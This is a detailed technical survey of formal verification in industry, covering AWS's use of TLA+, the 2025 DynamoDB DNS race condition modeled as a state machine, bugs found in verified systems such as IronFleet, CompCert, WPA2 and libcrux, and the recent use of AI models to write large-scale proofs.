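| S3 | Background redistribution of data | 645, PlusCal | 1 bug, and another in the first proposed fix |
| DynamoDB (database) | Replication and group membership | 939, TLA+ | 3 bugs |
| EBS (virtual disks) | Volume management | 102, PlusCal | 3 bugs |
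| Internal lock manager | Lock-free data structure | 223, PlusCal | More confidence, but a liveness bug missed |
| Internal lock manager | Replication and reconfiguration | 318, TLA+ | 1 bug, and an aggressive optimization verified |

The best-known result concerns DynamoDB. Tim Rath designed its replication algorithm and tested the code on a simulated network that lost, duplicated and reordered messages. He also ran long stress tests on real hardware and wrote detailed informal proofs, which exposed several bugs in early versions. He then learned TLA+ and specified the algorithm in a couple of weeks, and ran TLC on a cluster of ten machines. TLC found another bug, which could lose customers' data if a certain sequence of failures and recoveries coincided with other work. The shortest trace leading to the bug had 35 steps.

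Newcombe and colleagues argue against dismissing a coincidence of 35 steps as too unlikely to matter. They say that people are bad at estimating such probabilities in a system that handles over a million requests a second, and that AWS had seen combinations of events at least as complicated.

The method also made engineers bolder, because they could remove a lock or relax a message-ordering rule, then run the model checker to find out whether the faster design was still correct. New users, from entry level upward, got useful results after two or three weeks.

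The engineers missed the liveness bug in the lock manager because they had used TLC to check only safety properties. Adding a liveness property easily fixes that omission. Newcombe and colleagues had no such remedy for what they called sustained emergent performance degradation. For example, a server may pause briefly to free memory. Its clients time out and resend their requests, which adds to the load and slows the server further. The system becomes unavailable to customers even though it is not deadlocked and no step in this sequence is wrong.

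TLA+ can express an upper limit on response time, but AWS could not guarantee one because the underlying disks, networks and operating systems offer no firm time limits. AWS also tolerated brief slowdowns and wanted to rule out only prolonged ones. Its engineers knew of no feasible way to model a real system so that a tool could predict prolonged slowdowns.

### What Amazon added to TLA+

A decade later, Brooker and Desai described a much larger collection of methods in *Systems Correctness Practices at AWS*. Many engineers had found TLA+ hard to learn because it resembles mathematics more than programming. Since 2019 AWS has developed P, a language in which engineers describe a design as state machines that send each other messages. The S3 team used P when it changed S3 to guarantee that reading a file right after a write returns the new version.

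PObserve, a tool AWS built in 2023, checks whether the P specification allows the behavior recorded in the running system's logs. This gives engineers some evidence about the code, which neither P nor TLA+ provides alone. Much of AWS's other work on checking its code is testing. For example, AWS runs a distributed system inside a simulator that controls timing and message order, so a test can make a particular server fail at a particular moment. The company reserves proof for security boundaries, such as the one between a customer's virtual machine and the computer that hosts it.

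The slowdowns that Newcombe and colleagues could not handle are now called metastable failures, and Brooker and Desai count them among the most important causes of downtime in the cloud. AWS studies them with simulations, some of which add probabilities to existing TLA+ and P models. Brooker and Desai consider the tools for this still immature.

### The DynamoDB outage as a state machine

At 11:48 p.m. Pacific time on October 19, 2025, programs in Amazon's Northern Virginia region became unable to connect to the DynamoDB database. Programs find the database by looking up its name in DNS, the internet's directory, and DNS was returning an empty answer. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* traces this to a race condition, a bug that appears only when concurrent processes act in certain orders.

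A program called the Planner regularly produces a new DNS plan, which lists load balancers and how much traffic each should get. Three copies of another program, the Enactor, run independently and install the plans. Before installing a plan, an Enactor checks once that the plan is newer than the last one applied. When it has finished, it deletes plans much older than the one it just installed.

Two Enactors, 1 and 2, are enough to reproduce the race. Let *latest* be the number of the newest plan, *active* the plan that DNS uses, *deleted* the set of deleted plans, and *plan*[*e*] the plan that Enactor *e* is working on. Variables that an action does not mention keep their values.

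```
Init:        latest = 1, active = 1, deleted = {}, both Enactors idle

Plan:        latest' = latest + 1

Check(e):    when e is idle and latest > active:
             plan'[e] = latest, and e becomes ready

Apply(e):    when e is ready:
             if plan[e] is in deleted, e becomes idle
             otherwise active' = plan[e], and e becomes finished

CleanUp(e):  when e is finished:
             deleted' = deleted plus every plan below plan[e] - 1,
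             and e becomes idle
```

The invariant is that DNS never uses a deleted plan:

> *active* ∉ *deleted*

Eight steps are enough to break it.

| Step | *latest* | *active* | *deleted* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 | none |
| 1. The Planner makes plan 2 | 2 | 1 | none |
| 2. Enactor 1 checks plan 2 | 2 | 1 | none |
| 3. The Planner makes plan 3 | 3 | 1 | none |
| 4. The Planner makes plan 4 | 4 | 1 | none |
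| 5. Enactor 2 checks plan 4 | 4 | 1 | none |
| 6. Enactor 2 applies plan 4 | 4 | 4 | none |
| 7. Enactor 1 applies plan 2 | 4 | 2 | none |
| 8. Enactor 2 cleans up | 4 | 2 | 1 and 2 |

Enactor 1's check in step 2 was correct at the time but out of date by step 7. Enactor 2 then deleted plan 2 as too old, without taking into account that DNS had just gone back to it.

The number of plans can grow without bound, so an engineer has to set a limit for TLC. With a limit of three plans, TLC finds no error, because no plan becomes old enough for an Enactor to delete it while DNS is using it. With a limit of four, it finds the trace above. Even for a system this simple, checking a small instance can miss an error.

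The size of the actions is just as important. Metadata's *TLA+ Modeling of AWS outage DNS race condition* (2025), by the MongoDB researcher Murat Demirbas, builds on a model that Younas (2025) wrote in another language. Demirbas asked ChatGPT to translate it into TLA+. The translation put the Enactor's whole procedure into one atomic action, so the race could not happen. The race appeared once he split the procedure into three actions.

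One repair is to let an Enactor apply a plan only if the plan is newer than the active one at the moment of application. Then *active* can only increase, and two further conditions are enough to prove the invariant by induction for any number of plans: every deleted plan is older than the active one, and no finished Enactor holds a plan newer than the active one. The repaired design must also let an Enactor abandon an outdated plan, or the Enactor will wait forever. Checking the invariant would not reveal that this step is missing, because an Enactor that waits forever deletes nothing.

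In *A Correctness Approach for Modern Systems Software*, Brooker (2026) applies the same idea to locks. His library offers a "fenced" write, in which the database ensures, as part of the write, that the writer still holds the lock. The library also has an ordinary check, but a program that uses it must then act within a set time.

The small model leaves out a second fault. In the model, an Enactor can repair DNS by applying plan 4 again. The real Enactors could not, because each update also had to record the previously active plan in case an operator wanted to go back to it. That plan no longer existed and the code couldn't handle a missing plan, so operators had to restore the DNS records by hand.

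Engineers restored DynamoDB by 2:25 a.m., but the wider disruption lasted until 2:20 in the afternoon, largely because of the kind of failure that Newcombe and colleagues could not model. The system that manages Amazon's physical servers had lost contact with many of them. When DynamoDB returned, the management system tried to reconnect to them all, but this took so long that the attempts timed out before they finished and went back into the queue. Engineers had to limit incoming work and restart machines. A perfect TLA+ model of the DNS automation would have covered only the trigger, although without the trigger the outage would not have happened that night.

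### Had Amazon specified this component?

Amazon was known for using TLA+ on DynamoDB, so people asked whether the method had failed. In *Will there be a lesson learned on AWS 2025 East-1 Outage*, a thread on the TLA+ mailing list, Markus Kuppe quoted Amazon's 2022 paper on the database. According to the paper, engineers had specified the core replication protocol and rechecked it whenever a new feature affected it, but the quoted passage does not mention DNS.

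Craig Howard of the DynamoDB team said at Amazon's re:Invent conference that the team had many formal models but none of the system involved in the outage, according to Kazuya's automatically generated transcript in *AWS re:Invent 2025*. After the outage, the team built one in TLA+ with the help of Amazon Q, the company's AI assistant. The model showed that the original design was correct, but over the years the code had departed from it in small details that made the race condition possible. Howard concluded that a model from the design stage would not necessarily have helped.

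He also explained the delay that caused the race. The Enactors use a lock to take turns, and one failed to get it several times in a row, waiting longer and falling further behind. The designers had considered that an Enactor might install a slightly old plan, but had not considered one this old.

The team next gave Amazon Q the model and the code that had been running that day, and asked it how the two differed. Some differences were deliberate simplifications in the model, but others had led to the race. The engineers corrected the code, repeated the comparison, and had the fix in every region by October 28. A language model's comparison is much weaker evidence than a refinement proof, since it may overlook a difference. But it takes little enough effort to repeat after every change, which is useful because the design had been sound until people changed the code.

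### Testing the code against the specification

*Multi-Grained Specifications for Distributed System Model Checking and Verification* (2024) reports that gaps between model and code like the Enactor's are common, mainly because programmers optimize the code and seldom add the optimizations to the specification. In ZooKeeper, a service that other systems use to coordinate, the code carries out one atomic action of the protocol as several concurrent operations. A model of the protocol alone cannot reveal bugs that arise between those operations.

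MongoDB, a database company, tried two kinds of conformance checking in 2020. *eXtreme Modelling in Practice* (Davis, Hirschhorn and Schvimer, 2020) describes one of them, called trace-checking. The team recorded what the MongoDB server did while a program fed it random inputs, then tried to check whether the specification of its replication protocol allowed each recorded trace. This proved impractical because the specification was so abstract. One action in such a specification can correspond to many server operations spread over several threads. Someone then has to decide when the server has taken that action and what value every variable had at that moment.

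Their other experiment, which was highly successful, used the specification to generate tests for Realm Sync, which has to merge changes that several devices have made to the same data. The model checker works through the possible combinations of changes and calculates the correct result for each, and every combination becomes a test of the real code. Merging takes definite inputs and returns a definite output, so the engineers never had to reconstruct the internal state of a busy server.

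MongoDB later applied this to its storage engine, WiredTiger. Demirbas describes a specification of the company's database transactions in two modules, one for the protocol between machines and one for storage on each machine. The storage module can be tested against WiredTiger automatically because storage is also a separate component in the code.

Microsoft had more success with trace-checking on the Confidential Consortium Framework (CCF), which underlies some of its cloud products. CCF's servers use a method based on Raft, a widely used protocol, to keep their copies of the data consistent. The engineers wrote the TLA+ specification after the code. According to slides by Kuppe, traces from about 15 existing tests revealed several bugs in the specification, including in how it handled messages that carried no entries or several at once. Until the engineers fixed these bugs, TLC was checking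 a system that differed from the one Microsoft was running.

A log usually records only part of each state, so many runs of the specification may fit the same log, and the checker has to find only one. Metadata's *Smart Casual Verification of the Confidential Consortium Framework* (2025) reports that the checker validated a trace in under a second when it followed one possible run as far as it would go before trying another, but took an hour when it advanced all the possible runs together.

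CCF's own engineers then specified what clients may expect from the service, with little help from specialists. This took about a week of work and exposed a bug involving linearizability, the requirement that every transaction appear to take effect at a single moment between its start and end.

Tests cover only the situations that engineers set up, so some companies also check live systems. *How we continuously validate formal specifications in production* (Couvrat, 2026) describes how the monitoring company Datadog compares its production systems with TLA+ specifications. The comparison uncovered a subtle bug that ordinary testing had missed. But a check on a live system detects a violation only after it has happened.

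### Raft, a proved protocol with faulty implementations

Raft lets a group of servers agree on one sequence of commands, so they all end up with the same data. It divides time into numbered terms, and in each term the servers can elect at most one leader by majority vote. The leader adds commands to a log, and a command is final once a majority of servers have copied it. The most important property, state machine safety, is that no two servers ever apply different commands at the same log position. Researchers have proved this by hand and with a proof assistant, and Raft also has a TLA+ specification that programmers can follow.

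In July 2026 the testing company Antithesis reported bugs in every implementation of Raft it had tested, including HashiCorp Raft, Aeron Cluster, OpenRaft and MicroRaft. In the test Lim and two colleagues describe, three servers received random commands, and each kept a running fingerprint of the commands it had applied. The fingerprints should match after the same number of commands, but network interruptions were enough to make them differ.

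The worst bug in HashiCorp Raft came from an optimization. The proved protocol treats each server as a single process that finishes handling one message before it starts the next. HashiCorp's code mostly works this way, but it handles heartbeats, the short messages by which a leader shows that it is still there, on a separate thread. Suppose that server A has won the election for term 5, and that server B has since won the one for term 6. A has not heard about this and still considers itself the leader. The sequence is then:

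1. A client sends A a command X, and A's main thread starts to write a log entry for it.
2. B's heartbeat arrives, and the other thread changes A's current term from 5 to 6.
3. The main thread reads the current term, labels X with term 6, and sends it to the other servers.
4. B puts a different command, Y, at the same position, also with term 6.

Raft has only one legitimate leader per term, so servers treat two entries with the same position and term as identical. Here the entries differ, so some servers apply X while others apply Y. As with the Enactor, the code interrupted an operation that the design treated as a single step.

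Antithesis found two more bugs in HashiCorp Raft, both in features that the original TLA+ specification does not cover. In the first, a leadership handover fails at the wrong moment, and the old leader still records it as in progress. If that server is later elected again, it refuses every request. In the second, a server that has fallen behind receives the same snapshot of the data in an endless loop. Both are liveness failures, since the servers never make progress.

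In November, Antithesis' *Verifying formal models of Raft implementations* (2026) reported proofs for the designs that two libraries, HashiCorp Raft and etcd-raft, actually use. Claude Fable 5.2, an AI model from Anthropic, read the code and wrote the TLA+ models. People chose which features to include and which scenarios to check, and they reviewed the safety properties by hand. Antithesis then ran the libraries under simulated faults and checked the resulting traces against the models. It alternated between these tests, model checking and attempting proofs, and each of the three exposed either a bug in the code or an omission in the model. The team corrected whichever was wrong until the proofs succeeded and every test run conformed to the models.

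The finished proofs include state machine safety and the rule that a term has at most one leader. They also cover features missing from the original specification, such as snapshots and leadership transfers, and etcd-raft's method of changing group membership, which differs by design from the published protocol.

A few years ago the proofs alone would have made such a project too expensive for most companies. Proof attempts still sometimes fail. By November, the best AI model tested on TLAPS-Bench, a collection of 265 proof problems from specifications of real systems and protocols, had proved 44.3 percent of the 70 especially hard ones. Helwer (2026), in *The changing role of finite-state model checking*, writes that model checking used to give perhaps 80 percent of the confidence of a proof for 20 percent of the effort, and doubts that this still holds now that companies can buy a decent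 chance of a machine-written proof. But model checking was still useful in the Antithesis project, because a short failing trace shows an engineer what to fix, which a failed proof attempt often does not.

The theorems hold for the corrected designs, so they do not apply to a copy of either library without the fixes. They are about the TLA+ models, and the evidence that the code matches those models is test runs. Antithesis can produce far more unusual timings than an ordinary test suite, but a timing that never came up could still expose a difference between the code and the models. The listed properties are safety properties, so they do not rule out a leader getting stuck in its handover.

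## Failures in verified distributed systems, compilers and protocols

Other teams have gone further than Antithesis and proved the code itself correct, which should rule out the kind of mistake that HashiCorp's programmers made. People have still found serious bugs in such systems, nearly always in something the proof did not cover.

### Sixteen bugs in three verified systems

*An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) examined three research prototypes whose code came with machine-checked proofs. Verdi implements Raft, and IronFleet implements Paxos, an older protocol with the same purpose. Chapar is a database that guarantees causal consistency, so anyone who can see a reply can also see the message it answers.

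The team searched for more than eight months. They read the code and documentation, guessed where an assumption might be false, and wrote tests to check each guess. They also built a program that interfered with the network and the disk in ways the operating system permits, for example by duplicating a packet or cutting a disk write short. When they found a bug in one system, they looked for the same bug in the other two. They found 16 bugs in all.

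| Location | Bugs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Specification | 2 | IronFleet's specification let a server carry out one request twice |
| Verification tools | 3 | IronFleet's build tool reported success after the prover had crashed |
| Unverified code at the edges | 11 | Verdi erased its old snapshot before saving the new one, so a crash could lose data |

The edge code, which Fonseca and colleagues call the shim layer, connects the verified part to the network and the disk. Verdi's shim layer assumed that one call to the operating system would return a client's whole request. It used TCP, which can deliver a request in pieces, and the server crashed when that happened. Chapar's algorithm assumes a reliable network, but its servers exchanged updates over UDP, which can lose or repeat packets. When the network repeated an old update, the server applied it again over a newer one, and a reader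 could then see a reply without the message it answered. Chapar's developers correctly replied that causal consistency holds if the network behaves as their formal model says, but UDP doesn't behave that way.

One of the 11 bugs was in code that Rocq had generated from a verified function. The function lists the log entries a recovering server has missed and calls itself once for each entry. When a server had missed more than 500,000 requests, the leader ran out of stack memory and crashed. The proof did not cover how much memory the function would use.

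The fault in IronFleet's build tool was more alarming, because it could have let any mistake through. The tool read the verifier's first message, which gave the number of errors found, but not the next, which reported that the prover had crashed. Whenever the prover crashed this way, the tool accepted every program, even one that asserted a falsehood. The prover in the IronFleet package did crash, because the package combined a 64-bit program with 32-bit libraries.

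Fonseca and colleagues looked for mistakes in how the three verified systems implemented their protocols and found none. They counted 12 protocol bugs in a year of bug reports for four unverified systems, including ZooKeeper and Cassandra, with at least one in each system. They warn against comparing the totals, since the unverified systems are far larger and have many more users. But they also give a good reason to expect fewer protocol bugs in verified systems. A verified component can violate a proved property only if its developers make a mistake in the code and another in the specification or the tools that hides the first.

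### A request carried out twice

Suppose a client asks IronFleet to add one to a counter, the reply gets lost, and the client sends the request again. The server should recognize the repeat and not add one again. IronFleet's code did this by tracking a sequence number for each client, but the specification didn't require the server to handle repeats this way.

Fonseca and colleagues demonstrated the gap by changing seven lines of code so that the server no longer recognized repeated requests. The altered server still passed verification. They then combined IronFleet's specification with that of its example counter and proved that a single request to increase the counter could leave it at any value.

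IronFleet's developers said they already knew about this. They did not take linearizability to include executing each request exactly once, and said an application can filter out repeats itself. They added a comment to the source code saying so. Their definition may be defensible, but they evidently wanted exactly-once execution, because they had written code to filter out repeats. A programmer who relied on the word "linearizable" would have had no warning that the proof did not cover this property.

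Chapar's specification bug was simpler. A test program was supposed to check that a photo was visible whenever the post announcing it was visible. Inside a branch that ran only if the post was visible, the program mistakenly checked the post again instead of the photo, so the check could never fail.

To catch errors like these, Fonseca and colleagues recommend testing the specification by deliberately damaging the code. Their tool disables statements at random and runs the verifier again. If the damaged program still passes, the specification may not require whatever the missing code did. This takes a lot of computing. For three IronFleet functions, the tool needed an average of 18, 377 and 8,015 attempts to produce a version without the filter that still passed verification. A developer also has to choose which functions to damage and then judge the results, because a program can pass without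 code that only makes it faster even when the specification is correct.

### CompCert under random testing

CompCert is a C compiler whose developers proved in Rocq that the code it produces behaves as the source program does. In *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2011) tested it alongside ordinary compilers. Their tool, Csmith, writes random C programs, compiles each one with several compilers, runs the results and compares a checksum of the program's variables. If one compiler's checksum differs from the rest, that compiler is probably wrong. The hard part was writing programs with only one correct result, because the C standard lists 191 kinds of undefined behavior and 52 more that it leaves partly open.

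In three years they reported more than 325 bugs. Every compiler they tested crashed on some valid program and silently mistranslated another, including CompCert. Its first silent error was in this function:

```
int bar (unsigned x) {
    return -1 <= (1 && x);
}
```

The expression in brackets is 0 or 1, and −1 is less than either, so the function should always return 1. CompCert 1.6 for PowerPC made it return 0 because it compared the two numbers as unsigned integers, which turns −1 into a very large number. This bug and five like it were in the front end, which translated the C source into the simpler language where the proof began. The proved part then correctly translated the incorrect program it received from the front end.

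Two other bugs came from the formal model of the processor. A PowerPC instruction has only 16 bits for the size of a stack frame, but the model set no limit, so CompCert sometimes produced invalid instructions. The developers had assumed that the assembler, which runs after CompCert, would reject sizes that were too large, and it did.

Yang and colleagues wrote of the proved core, by contrast, that "the middle-end bugs we found in all other compilers are absent" (the middle end is the part that optimizes the program). By early 2011, the development version of CompCert was the only compiler tested in which Csmith could find no wrong-code errors, despite about six years of processor time spent searching.

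Later work did find bugs in the core. *SoK* (2024), a survey of guarantees in software security, reports that Kang and colleagues found one in the verified analysis of what values a variable can hold, where the specification was too weak. Another bug, in a verified helper function, went undetected because the proof relied on a false axiom.

Partly in response to the Csmith reports, CompCert's main developer extended the proof to cover C's rules for converting between kinds of integers. The specification grew to include those rules, and the proof would not detect any mistake in how they were stated, just as it had not detected the earlier mistakes in the front end. Yang and colleagues pointed out that a verified compiler is only as good as its descriptions of the source and target languages, which are complex and easy to get wrong.

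### The WPA2 handshake and the missing installation

WPA2 encrypts the traffic on Wi-Fi networks. A laptop and an access point start with a shared secret, which on a home network comes from the password, and derive a fresh session key from it in four messages:

1. The access point sends a random number.
2. The laptop replies with a random number of its own. Both sides can now compute the session key from the secret and the two numbers.
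3. The access point confirms that it has the key.
4. The laptop acknowledges this and installs the key, which means handing it to the component that encrypts data.

*A Modular Correctness Proof of IEEE 802.11i and TLS* (He, Sundararajan and colleagues, 2005) proves two properties of this handshake. Key secrecy means that if only the two honest parties know the shared secret, only they know the session key. Authentication means that when one party completes the handshake, the other took part in it and their records of the messages agree.

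Twelve years later, *Key Reinstallation Attacks* (Vanhoef and Piessens, 2017) showed how to decrypt traffic on networks that used it. Radio messages often get lost, so the access point sends message 3 again if no acknowledgment arrives. An attacker who relays the traffic between the two sides can trigger this by holding back message 4. The laptop then receives message 3 a second time, installs the same key again, and restarts the counter that numbers its packets.

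The counter matters because WPA2 combines each packet with a stream of bits computed from the key and the packet's number. If two packets *p*₁ and *p*₂ have the same number under the same key, they also share the stream *k*. Writing ⊕ for the operation that combines two strings bit by bit, the encrypted packets *c*₁ and *c*₂ satisfy

> *c*₁ ⊕ *c*₂ = (*p*₁ ⊕ *k*) ⊕ (*p*₂ ⊕ *k*) = *p*₁ ⊕ *p*₂.

An attacker who knows or can guess *p*₁ can therefore read *p*₂. The flaw was worse on Android 6.0 and some Linux systems. As a precaution, their Wi-Fi software erased the key from memory after installing it, so the second time it installed an all-zero key.

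The attack does not contradict the 2005 theorem, as Vanhoef and Piessens pointed out. The attacker never learns the negotiated session key and cannot impersonate either side in the handshake. But the theorem was about the secrecy of the key, and users wanted their traffic to stay secret. The formal model did not specify when a device installs the key, so it could not represent a device that installs the same key twice.

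The repair was simple. A device checks whether the key is already in use and, if so, does not reset the packet counter. A patched device still works with an unpatched one. But in 2018 Vanhoef and Piessens got around part of the official fix by combining ordinary key messages with those that a device exchanges when it wakes from sleep. In *A Formal Analysis of IEEE 802.11's WPA2*, Cremers, Kiesl and Medinger (2020) then built the first formal model detailed enough to reveal key reinstallation. The model included key installation, packet counters, the separate group-key handshake and sleep mode, and they used it to prove that the patched protocol meets its security goals.

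The extra detail made the proof much harder to organize. The 2005 team had proved properties of each part separately and then combined the results, but Cremers and colleagues found that the mechanisms interact so closely that this approach was unlikely to work. The standard is more than 3,000 pages long, and their model was still far from complete. In 2021 Vanhoef published further Wi-Fi flaws. These were in how devices split and combine packets, which the model did not cover.

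### The dispute over libcrux

Cryptographic code suits formal proof unusually well, since a published standard already states what each function must compute. Cryspen maintains libcrux, a cryptographic library written in Rust. It implements ML-KEM and ML-DSA, US standards for key exchange and digital signatures that should withstand quantum computers. A tool called hax translates the Rust code into F*, where the developers prove properties of it.

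A bug that came to light in November 2025 made libcrux give different results on different processors. *Verification Theatre* (Kobeissi, 2026) reports that it caused decryption failures in the messaging app Signal. In *The strengths and limits of formal verification* (2026), Bhargavan, Cryspen's chief research scientist, admitted that he introduced the bug in fallback code that never ran on the newer machines he used for testing.

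Kobeissi counts 13 vulnerabilities in libcrux and a related library, hpke-rs, nine of them in unverified code. One disabled a check on ML-DSA signatures. In the smallest version of the scheme, every number in a valid signature must be below 130,994, but the code used a limit of 262,066 because somebody had doubled a constant. The signature format cannot hold a number above 131,072, so the check could never fail, and a malicious signer could produce signatures that libcrux accepted and other software rejected. Symbolic Software's *Even More Bugs in Cryspen’s libcrux* (2026) reports that Cryspen fixed this in March and credited the finder.

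Bhargavan replied to the first reports on February 12. He wrote that verification covers only some modules, that the rest needs review and testing like any other code, and that "so far, no bugs have been found in the verified code". He also described an older library, HACL\*, which consists of 245,000 lines of verified F* code and the 135,000 lines a compiler produces from them. In nine years, its developers had twice found errors in the specifications, and users had more often found bugs in the 1,800 lines of unverified C around it.

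On the same day, Symbolic Software's *We Found Bugs in CE Labs’ Verified Code* (2026), which calls Cryspen "CE Labs", described three errors in the specifications and proofs for ML-KEM. One concerned decompression, which turns a *d*-bit number *y* back into a larger one. The standard requires *y* × 3329 / 2^*d*, rounded to the nearest integer. Programmers round this way by adding half the divisor, here 2^(*d*−1), to the numerator before dividing. The formal specification added 1664 instead, which is right for compression, where the divisor is 3329. With *d* = 4 and *y* = 1, the correct answer is 208, but the specification gives 312.

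The running code did this correctly, as it did for the other two errors, so Bhargavan's statement is true if "verified code" means only the Rust, but not if it includes the mathematics that the Rust was supposed to match. An attempt to finish the proofs would have exposed the mistake, because the code and the specification give different answers and no sound proof could have connected them. Symbolic Software is therefore wrong to add that finished proofs would have shown the code correct against the wrong definition.

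Nobody had finished verifying Cryspen's ML-KEM code. The module that linked the encryption code to the specification was on a list of modules whose proofs F* accepts without checking, although Cryspen's documentation marked it as verified. The build system also skipped slow proofs by default, and one of these contained the false claim that numbers of up to 12 bits always fit in one bit. Bhargavan wrote that developers accept a change only after all the code passes verification, but Symbolic Software found no automated run that enabled the slow proofs. The ML-KEM errors are therefore better evidence of the risk of leaving proofs unchecked than of a weakness in formal proof itself.

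The remaining error, in ML-DSA, is harder to catch. A definition meant to multiply *x* by *y* multiplied *x* by itself. F* hid the definition from its solver and gave the solver unproved axioms that describe ordinary multiplication. Symbolic Software concludes that every proof built on these axioms is unsound. This seems too strong, since a proof that uses only the axioms still reaches conclusions true of real multiplication. But the definition contradicts the axioms, so a proof that used both could establish anything.

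Symbolic Software has a stake in the dispute. It sells cryptographic audits, released a competitor to hpke-rs in May, and says that Cryspen blocked its GitHub account and closed its proposed fixes. An advisory that Cryspen published on February 12, reproduced by GCVE (2026), credits Kobeissi with first reporting some of the bugs. flyingpenguin's *RustSec Integrity Breach Hides Dangerous Crypto Flaw* quotes Bhargavan as telling The Register that "we did not do great with these advisories." Anyone can check the technical findings by redoing the arithmetic, so they do not depend on how either company behaved.

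Kobeissi recommends stating exactly which modules a proof covers and running every proof automatically, which takes little work compared with writing a proof. He found the same types of failure in Amazon's verified cryptographic library, but reports that the two projects differ considerably in how they document and check their proofs.

Proving the whole path from the standard to the code takes far more work. Apple described such a project in *A blueprint for formal verification of Apple corecrypto* (2026). Its proofs for ML-KEM and ML-DSA took more than 50,000 steps. They revealed a missing step in an early version of ML-DSA that could, in rare cases, have produced wrong results that no existing test would have detected. Apple still has to trust the compiler, and relies on ordinary testing for some message sizes and for leaks of information.

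Another way to deal with the compiler is to prove properties of the machine code it produces. In *AlphaProof Code*, Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues (2026) did this for part of Signal's library in November, using AI agents to write about 6.5 million lines of proof. People still have to trust about 26,000 lines of specifications and descriptions of the processor. The proofs cover a small program for one-to-one messaging and leave out the rest of the library (EconoTimes, *Google DeepMind Uses AlphaProof Code to Verify a Compiled Signal Harness*, 2026).

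### Side effects of proof

Developers often change a system so that they can prove something about it. In *BP*, Murray and van Oorschot (2018) use the term "side effects" for both these changes and the restrictions that users must observe to keep the proof's assumptions true. They argue that some side effects may make a system less secure, and that nobody has a systematic way to weigh them against the benefits. The fixed schedule that seL4 needed for its confidentiality proof is one such restriction.

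IronFleet's developers proved that every message fits into a single UDP packet, which prevented the crashes that oversized packets caused in Verdi. To do so, they limited the application's entire state to what one packet can hold. Fast servers usually run several threads at once, but none of the three systems that Fonseca and colleagues studied did, because proofs about threads that share memory are extremely difficult.

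Verification tools can also make code harder to read. In libcrux, the function that decodes ML-DSA signatures used to stop as soon as it found an error. The developers rewrote it to set a flag and leave the loop, because the original form triggered a bug in Eurydice, a tool that translates their Rust into C. The rewritten function lacked a check on the last row of its input. Symbolic Software believes the rewrite made this omission harder to spot, but does not know whether the earlier version also lacked the check.

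Users may also be less careful with a system they believe has been proved secure. In February 2018, Murray and van Oorschot found over 8,300 web pages that mentioned seL4 together with words like "unhackable" or "bug free", even though the project's own website explained why its proofs don't guarantee this. It is hard for users to check the theorem themselves. Benjamin Pierce, a leading researcher in the field, needed about a week of work to understand seL4's main theorem well enough to give two lectures on it.

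## Proofs written by AI and the specifications behind them

In October 2026 Anthropic and Theorem, a formal methods company, announced proofs that programs built from 123 open-source libraries do not crash. Claude, Anthropic's language model, wrote about 180 million lines of proofs in Rocq. The work took a few weeks, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), whereas the seL4 team had needed about 20 person-years for 200,000 lines. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) argues that expense, which kept formal verification out of most software, is no longer an obstacle. The value of these proofs depends on the theorem being proved, and the two companies chose one that is unusually easy to state.

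### From a fuzz test to a theorem

Fuzzing means running a program on many random inputs and checking whether it crashes. Google's OSS-Fuzz project does this for open-source libraries. A library doesn't run on its own, so its developers write a harness, a short program that takes a string of bytes and passes it to the library. The harness for an XML library, for example, may pass the bytes to the parser and then free the memory the parser used. Most random strings are not valid XML, but the parser should reject them without crashing.

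Such a harness is already most of a specification. It determines which code runs and where the input enters, and the expected outcome is the same for every input. To get a theorem, one only has to replace "the inputs we tried" with "all inputs". For each of 239 harnesses, Claude proved a statement of this form:

> For every input shorter than 64 MB, the compiled program exits normally, without a crash, a memory-safety error or a failed assertion.

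The compiled program consists of the harness and the library, translated into machine instructions for a RISC-V processor. Reading past the end of an array is one example of a memory-safety error. An assertion is a check in the code that stops the program when something has gone wrong. The theorem applies to a formal model in which the program runs as a single thread under Linux with a fixed amount of memory.

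Fuzzing can only sample a program's possible inputs, because the number of inputs shorter than 64 MB has more than 150 million digits. OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) reports that trying to prove the theorems exposed hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed. One, in the XML library libexpat, let certain inputs overflow a buffer. Claude also wrote patches, and where a program needed one, the theorem covers only the patched version. Anthropic is publishing the proofs for programs that needed no changes, along with the specifications of programs that Claude could not verify.

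A program of 18,000 instructions took around 600,000 lines of proof, or about 33 lines per instruction. Nobody is going to read that much, but nobody has to, because a checker rejects any invalid proof. Kleppmann (2025) had pointed out a year earlier, in *Prediction*, that it therefore hardly matters if a model hallucinates while writing a proof, since the model has to try again after each rejection.

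### Why machine code

The bugs in lean-zip show why Anthropic and Theorem worked on compiled programs. Lean-zip implements the zlib compression format in Lean, with proofs about the Lean code. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* (kirancodes.me) describes fuzzing it. In the results quoted by jmason.ie (2026), 105 million runs produced no memory errors in the code generated from the Lean program, which is a very good record for a program that handles compressed data.

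Fuzzing found two bugs, both in code the proofs didn't cover. One was a buffer overflow in the Lean runtime, the supporting code that compiled Lean programs rely on. The other was a denial-of-service bug in an unverified parser. The theorems about compression remained true, just as the theorems about verified servers did when Fonseca and colleagues crashed those servers through unverified code at their edges. The runtime bug is more worrying because other Lean programs use the same runtime.

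A proof about the complete compiled program would have exposed the overflow, because that program includes the runtime's instructions. Such a proof also doesn't require trusting the compiler, and the same method works for every language that compiles to the same kind of processor. Leip (2026), in *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification*, gives these reasons for a similar project on x86, which is harder to model than RISC-V but much more widely used.

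Some assumptions remain. Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, still considers the trusted part huge, because it includes descriptions of what every processor instruction does and how Linux treats a running program. An error in either description could make the theorem false for real machines. The Anthropic proofs also don't cover multithreaded programs, libraries loaded at run time, or faulty hardware. Excluding multithreaded programs is a serious restriction because most large server programs use several threads, although many parsers and decoders don't need them.

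### A property that suits every program

A person can specify that a program must not crash without knowing the program's purpose. Reading past the end of an array is an error in both an XML parser and an image decoder, so a single definition could serve for all 239 harnesses. Fuzzers also rely on such general definitions of failure, because they must detect failures automatically without a correct output to compare against.

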